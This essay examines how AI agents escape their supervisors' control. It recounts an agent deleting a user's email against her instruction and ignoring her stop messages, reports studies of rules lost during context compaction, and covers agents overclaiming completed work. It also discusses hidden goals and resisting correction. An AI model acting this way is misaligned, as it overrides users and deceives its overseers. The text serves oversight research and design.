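Yue's posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, include a screenshot of the exchange. The agent was running commands to trash every message older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer that hosted it and stopped it there.

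Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue thought compaction had lost her instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. Her explanation is plausible, but nobody seems to have published the compaction summary that would confirm it. Another possible cause is a leftover instruction to "be proactive". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted all the instructions of this kind she could find in the agent's files, and said she might have missed one.

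Yue sent the stop messages while the deletions were going on, so a lost instruction can't explain why the messages failed. Either the harness didn't pass them to the model between tool calls, or the model received them and carried on. In both cases the messages were only requests. Ending the program on its host computer worked because it didn't depend on the model's response. A supervisor needs a stop control that ends the program directly, and it has to work from a phone if the supervisor has only a phone at hand.

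### Repeating the accident on purpose

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled an experiment on Yue's case. They gave GPT-OSS-120B tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. They then sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletion.

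| Stage of the session | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The rule remained in the summary in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so the failure can happen the way Yue explained it. This is weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would give, because the sessions combine 20 random seeds with five versions of the message.

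The 13 deletions after the user restated the rule need another explanation. In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary also changed the task from making suggestions to deleting promotional and spam emails. Restating the rule doesn't correct a false description of the task.

A larger study found a similar problem. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do what the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule while the full history was in context. After compaction, they broke the rules 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The summaries were deliberately short, which probably raised these figures.

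Chen then edited the summaries that GLM-5.1 received. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out and never broke it when Chen put it back. Since nothing else changed, the missing rule must have caused the violations. The summariser also mattered more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases when working from its own summaries and in 53% when working from DeepSeek's.

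### Which rules survive?

Estimates of how many rules survive compaction vary widely. In the wider tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept an average of 17% of users' rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of 269 instructions survived the next compaction.

Part of the gap probably comes from the test material. Wang and colleagues used mostly open models and usually put one rule at the start of a very long history, often stitched together from separate conversations. A summariser might reasonably treat such a rule as out of date. But stitching can't explain the whole gap, because no method they tested kept more than 28.6% of the rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks. The choice of model also makes a large difference. In the benchmark runs where agents had three rules to follow, Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average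 of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73, although they were prompted to include constraints.

For a supervisor, the average matters less than which instructions disappear:

| Type of instruction in real coding sessions | Share lost at the next compaction |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle, Bhatnagar and their colleagues, who ran that study, suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue. An agent can also use its half-finished files to work out what it is building, but those files don't show that the user told it not to touch a particular folder.

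Chen found a similar imbalance. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local policies, such as a spending limit, and by only 6 points for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disclosing personal data. A safety test that covers only the second kind of rule would miss most of the problem.

### Limits that don't depend on the conversation

One remedy is to store the rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each of the user's messages and copy any rules to a list, which the harness attached to every summary. More than 90% of the rules survived, and the agent's choices followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions. Chen's version, called constraint pinning, restores the rules' exact wording after each compaction. It added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main test, and agents still completed 99% of the actions the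 rules allowed.

Where a rule is placed also matters. When Chen put a rule in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many harnesses never summarise, compaction caused no extra violations. When the same rule was in an ordinary user message, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points. Yue gave her rule in the chat, as an ordinary user message.

Pinning keeps a rule in the model's context, but the model still has to follow it. A permission works even if the model has never seen the rule. If Yue's agent had held a mailbox credential that allowed reading but not deleting, its delete commands would have failed no matter how badly the summary described the task. The limit would have had to be set on the mailbox account, because her agent was typing general-purpose commands and removing a "delete" tool from the harness would probably not have stopped it.

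Permissions suit rules that match a single operation, such as "don't delete anything", but not rules like "keep anything my accountant might need". Permissions also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability. That may be why developers so often leave rules as text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agents' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

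### What is a progress report worth?

Yue could at least see her agent's commands, but many supervisors see only their agents' reports. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against the records of the work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

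In a separate collection of claims that users had challenged, 69% overstated success. In one case, a user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist when the program needed them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code skipped every instruction it should have run, because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit but had no evidence that it worked.

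An agent's progress reports can be less accurate during a task than at the end. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents in simulated customer service end each message with a tag for the stage they had reached. Software replayed each conversation to work out the true stage. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before their first change and after their last, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. Among the models that did worst mid-task, most wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed. A harness that relied on such a tag could make the agent repeat finished work.

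Newer models failed at a different stage. GPT-6 Astra's reports were right every time mid-task but only 48% of the time once the task was complete, even after the researchers disregarded a formatting fault. Some of those late errors may come from wording, since a model might not call a task "completed" when it has passed the customer to a human. Still, a supervisor can't assume that an agent whose final messages are accurate also gives accurate updates along the way. Asking again may not help, because in the three models with the steepest mid-task drop, every mid-task report was wrong in 44% to 67% of the runs that had several.

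An inaccurate report doesn't show that the agent lost track of its task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing sets of files that fitted easily into their context windows. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The agent may have lost track of the unopened files or skipped them. Whatever the cause, agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened everything.

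### Evidence the agent didn't write

Smyth and colleagues detected the gaps by comparing each report with the log of tool calls, and a supervisor can do the same. The log can prove that an agent never opened a file, but not that it understood a file it opened. The best way to verify other claims is to check the results directly, by rerunning a test, reading the list of changes in version control, or looking in a mailbox's trash folder.

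*Push Your Agent* (2026) builds this kind of check into the harness for tasks with a target number, $N$. An outside program decides which items are valid, and the error in the agent's own count is

$$\frac{|\text{reported count} - \text{valid count}|}{\max(1, N)}$$

Suppose an agent has to find 50 suppliers and reports 50, but eight are duplicates and two no longer trade. The valid count is 40 and the error is $10/50 = 0.2$. The harness blocks the agent from finishing, or handing the question back to the user, until the valid count reaches 50. This prevents the agent from falsely reporting that it is done, but it could also cause the repetition it is meant to expose. If only 45 valid suppliers exist, the agent can only keep searching until its budget runs out.

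Models can also check reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the records of the run. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector can't check a claim about something the harness didn't log.

### When the supervisor loses track

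Long runs are also hard on the people who have to act on this evidence. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to the problems of its human operator. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and an understanding of what has happened, and operators get little practice at either while the automation runs well.

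Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument by giving people an expert system for a navigation task. When the system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness had most likely dropped because people had shifted from doing the task to passively following it. They also found that people stayed more aware when they had more control.

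*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better on routine work and had a lower workload, but they did worse when the automation failed, especially if it had been choosing actions as well as analysing information. Agents also choose actions, so the people who oversee them may have the same problem. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which behave in ways that simple tasks don't reveal. Supervising a coding agent also differs from operating a failing plant, because the supervisor can usually pause the work and read the log.

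Experienced users of Claude Code seem to replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. These figures don't measure how many problems users missed.

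Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions where one permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused that request 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate model that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

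Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and testers with nothing of their own at stake may have been less careful than usual. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it fits ordinary use, in which people approve 97% of such requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of these users presumably just changed their minds about what they wanted, but people evidently do think about a plan. They will probably pay more attention to a few decisions that matter than to hundreds of routine ones.

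### Signals worth logging

A supervisor who can't watch every step needs the harness to flag the ones worth checking. Ordinary logs do this poorly. Shah and Kathrotia cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent runs on which the best of three early methods identified the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. They propose keeping a record of every compaction that lists which rules and identifiers the summary kept or dropped and links to the full transcript. If Yue's harness had kept such a record, she could have checked her explanation in a minute.

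Each of these signals can also have an innocent cause:

| What to log | What it may reveal | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same call and result, three times or more | A loop | The agent is waiting for a long job |
| A file read again soon after compaction | The summary dropped its contents | The agent is checking the file before an edit |
| A rule missing from the new summary | A lost instruction | The rule has expired, or the standing instructions contain it |
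| A file in the report but not in the log | An overclaim | A second agent opened it and has its own log |
| No new verified progress for many steps | The agent is stuck | The task needs a long investigation first |

Innocent causes can make an alarm useless. Let $\pi$ be the share of runs that fail, $s$ the share of failed runs that set off the alarm, and $f$ the share of successful runs that do. Then

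$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one run in five fails. With the rates Jha and colleagues found for Gemini 3 Flash, the chance of failure is 17% after an alarm for any repeated step ($s = 0.59$, $f = 0.71$) and 54% after an alarm for a wrongly approved answer ($s = 0.66$, $f = 0.14$). The second alarm is far more useful, but it requires an independent check of the answer.

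Repeats therefore work better as an alarm if the harness counts only exact loops and raises the alarm only when verified progress has also stalled. Refetching is mostly a sign of extra work, as in Liu's compaction experiment. A jump in lookups after a particular compaction is a good reason to read the summary it produced, but not to stop the run.

A missing rule should always trigger an alarm, because the agent can do harm before anything else looks wrong. Software can check for identifiers such as file names by matching text, but a summary may reword a rule. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose that a model check for each rule and that the harness block or repair any summary that lacks one. The harness could also show the supervisor the current rules after each compaction. Five lines are much easier to read than a transcript, and the supervisor may know that a rule is out of date. If Yue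 had approved the deletions, for example, a list from which rules were never removed would still have included the instruction to wait.

### Would a steadier agent be more dangerous?

Agents that are better at holding a goal could be more dangerous. Menon and colleagues argue that agents' inability to hold a goal over a long context currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation. Agents that resist drift would not have this limit and might also resist correction.

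*The Hot Mess of AI* emphasises accidents instead. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's error into two parts,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

and calls the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, all of it variance. The first fails like a system that consistently pursues the wrong objective, and the second fails unpredictably, which the paper compares to an industrial accident. Its experiments found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer and took more actions. More capable models became more coherent on easy tasks, while on hard ones the trend was towards incoherence.

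The recreated inbox partly fits this picture, because the same request led to deletions in only a minority of sessions. But the errors that matter to a supervisor also lean in a consistent direction. Summaries lose prohibitions about six times as often as they lose descriptions of what to build, and agents' reports overstate success. An agent can therefore drift towards doing more than its user allowed, and then claim to have done more than it did, without having any hidden goal.

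How much protection forgetfulness gives against a hidden goal depends on where the goal is stored. A goal built into the model by training would survive every compaction, while the user's prohibition might not. A scheme with many dependent steps would be more fragile because the agent would have to remember its progress, but an agent with its own notes file could write that down. Menon and colleagues gave their agents goals openly in the instructions, so their results don't measure how well an agent could pursue a secret one. Most of their newer models held to those goals under pressure, which suggests that any protection drift provides is already shrinking.

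Training a model to stay on task makes it better at pursuing any goal it has, including one its developers don't know about. Permissions, pinned rules and outside checks reduce accidents without that side effect, and a supervisor can inspect all three. Memory is also safer when the supervisor can read the agent's notes.
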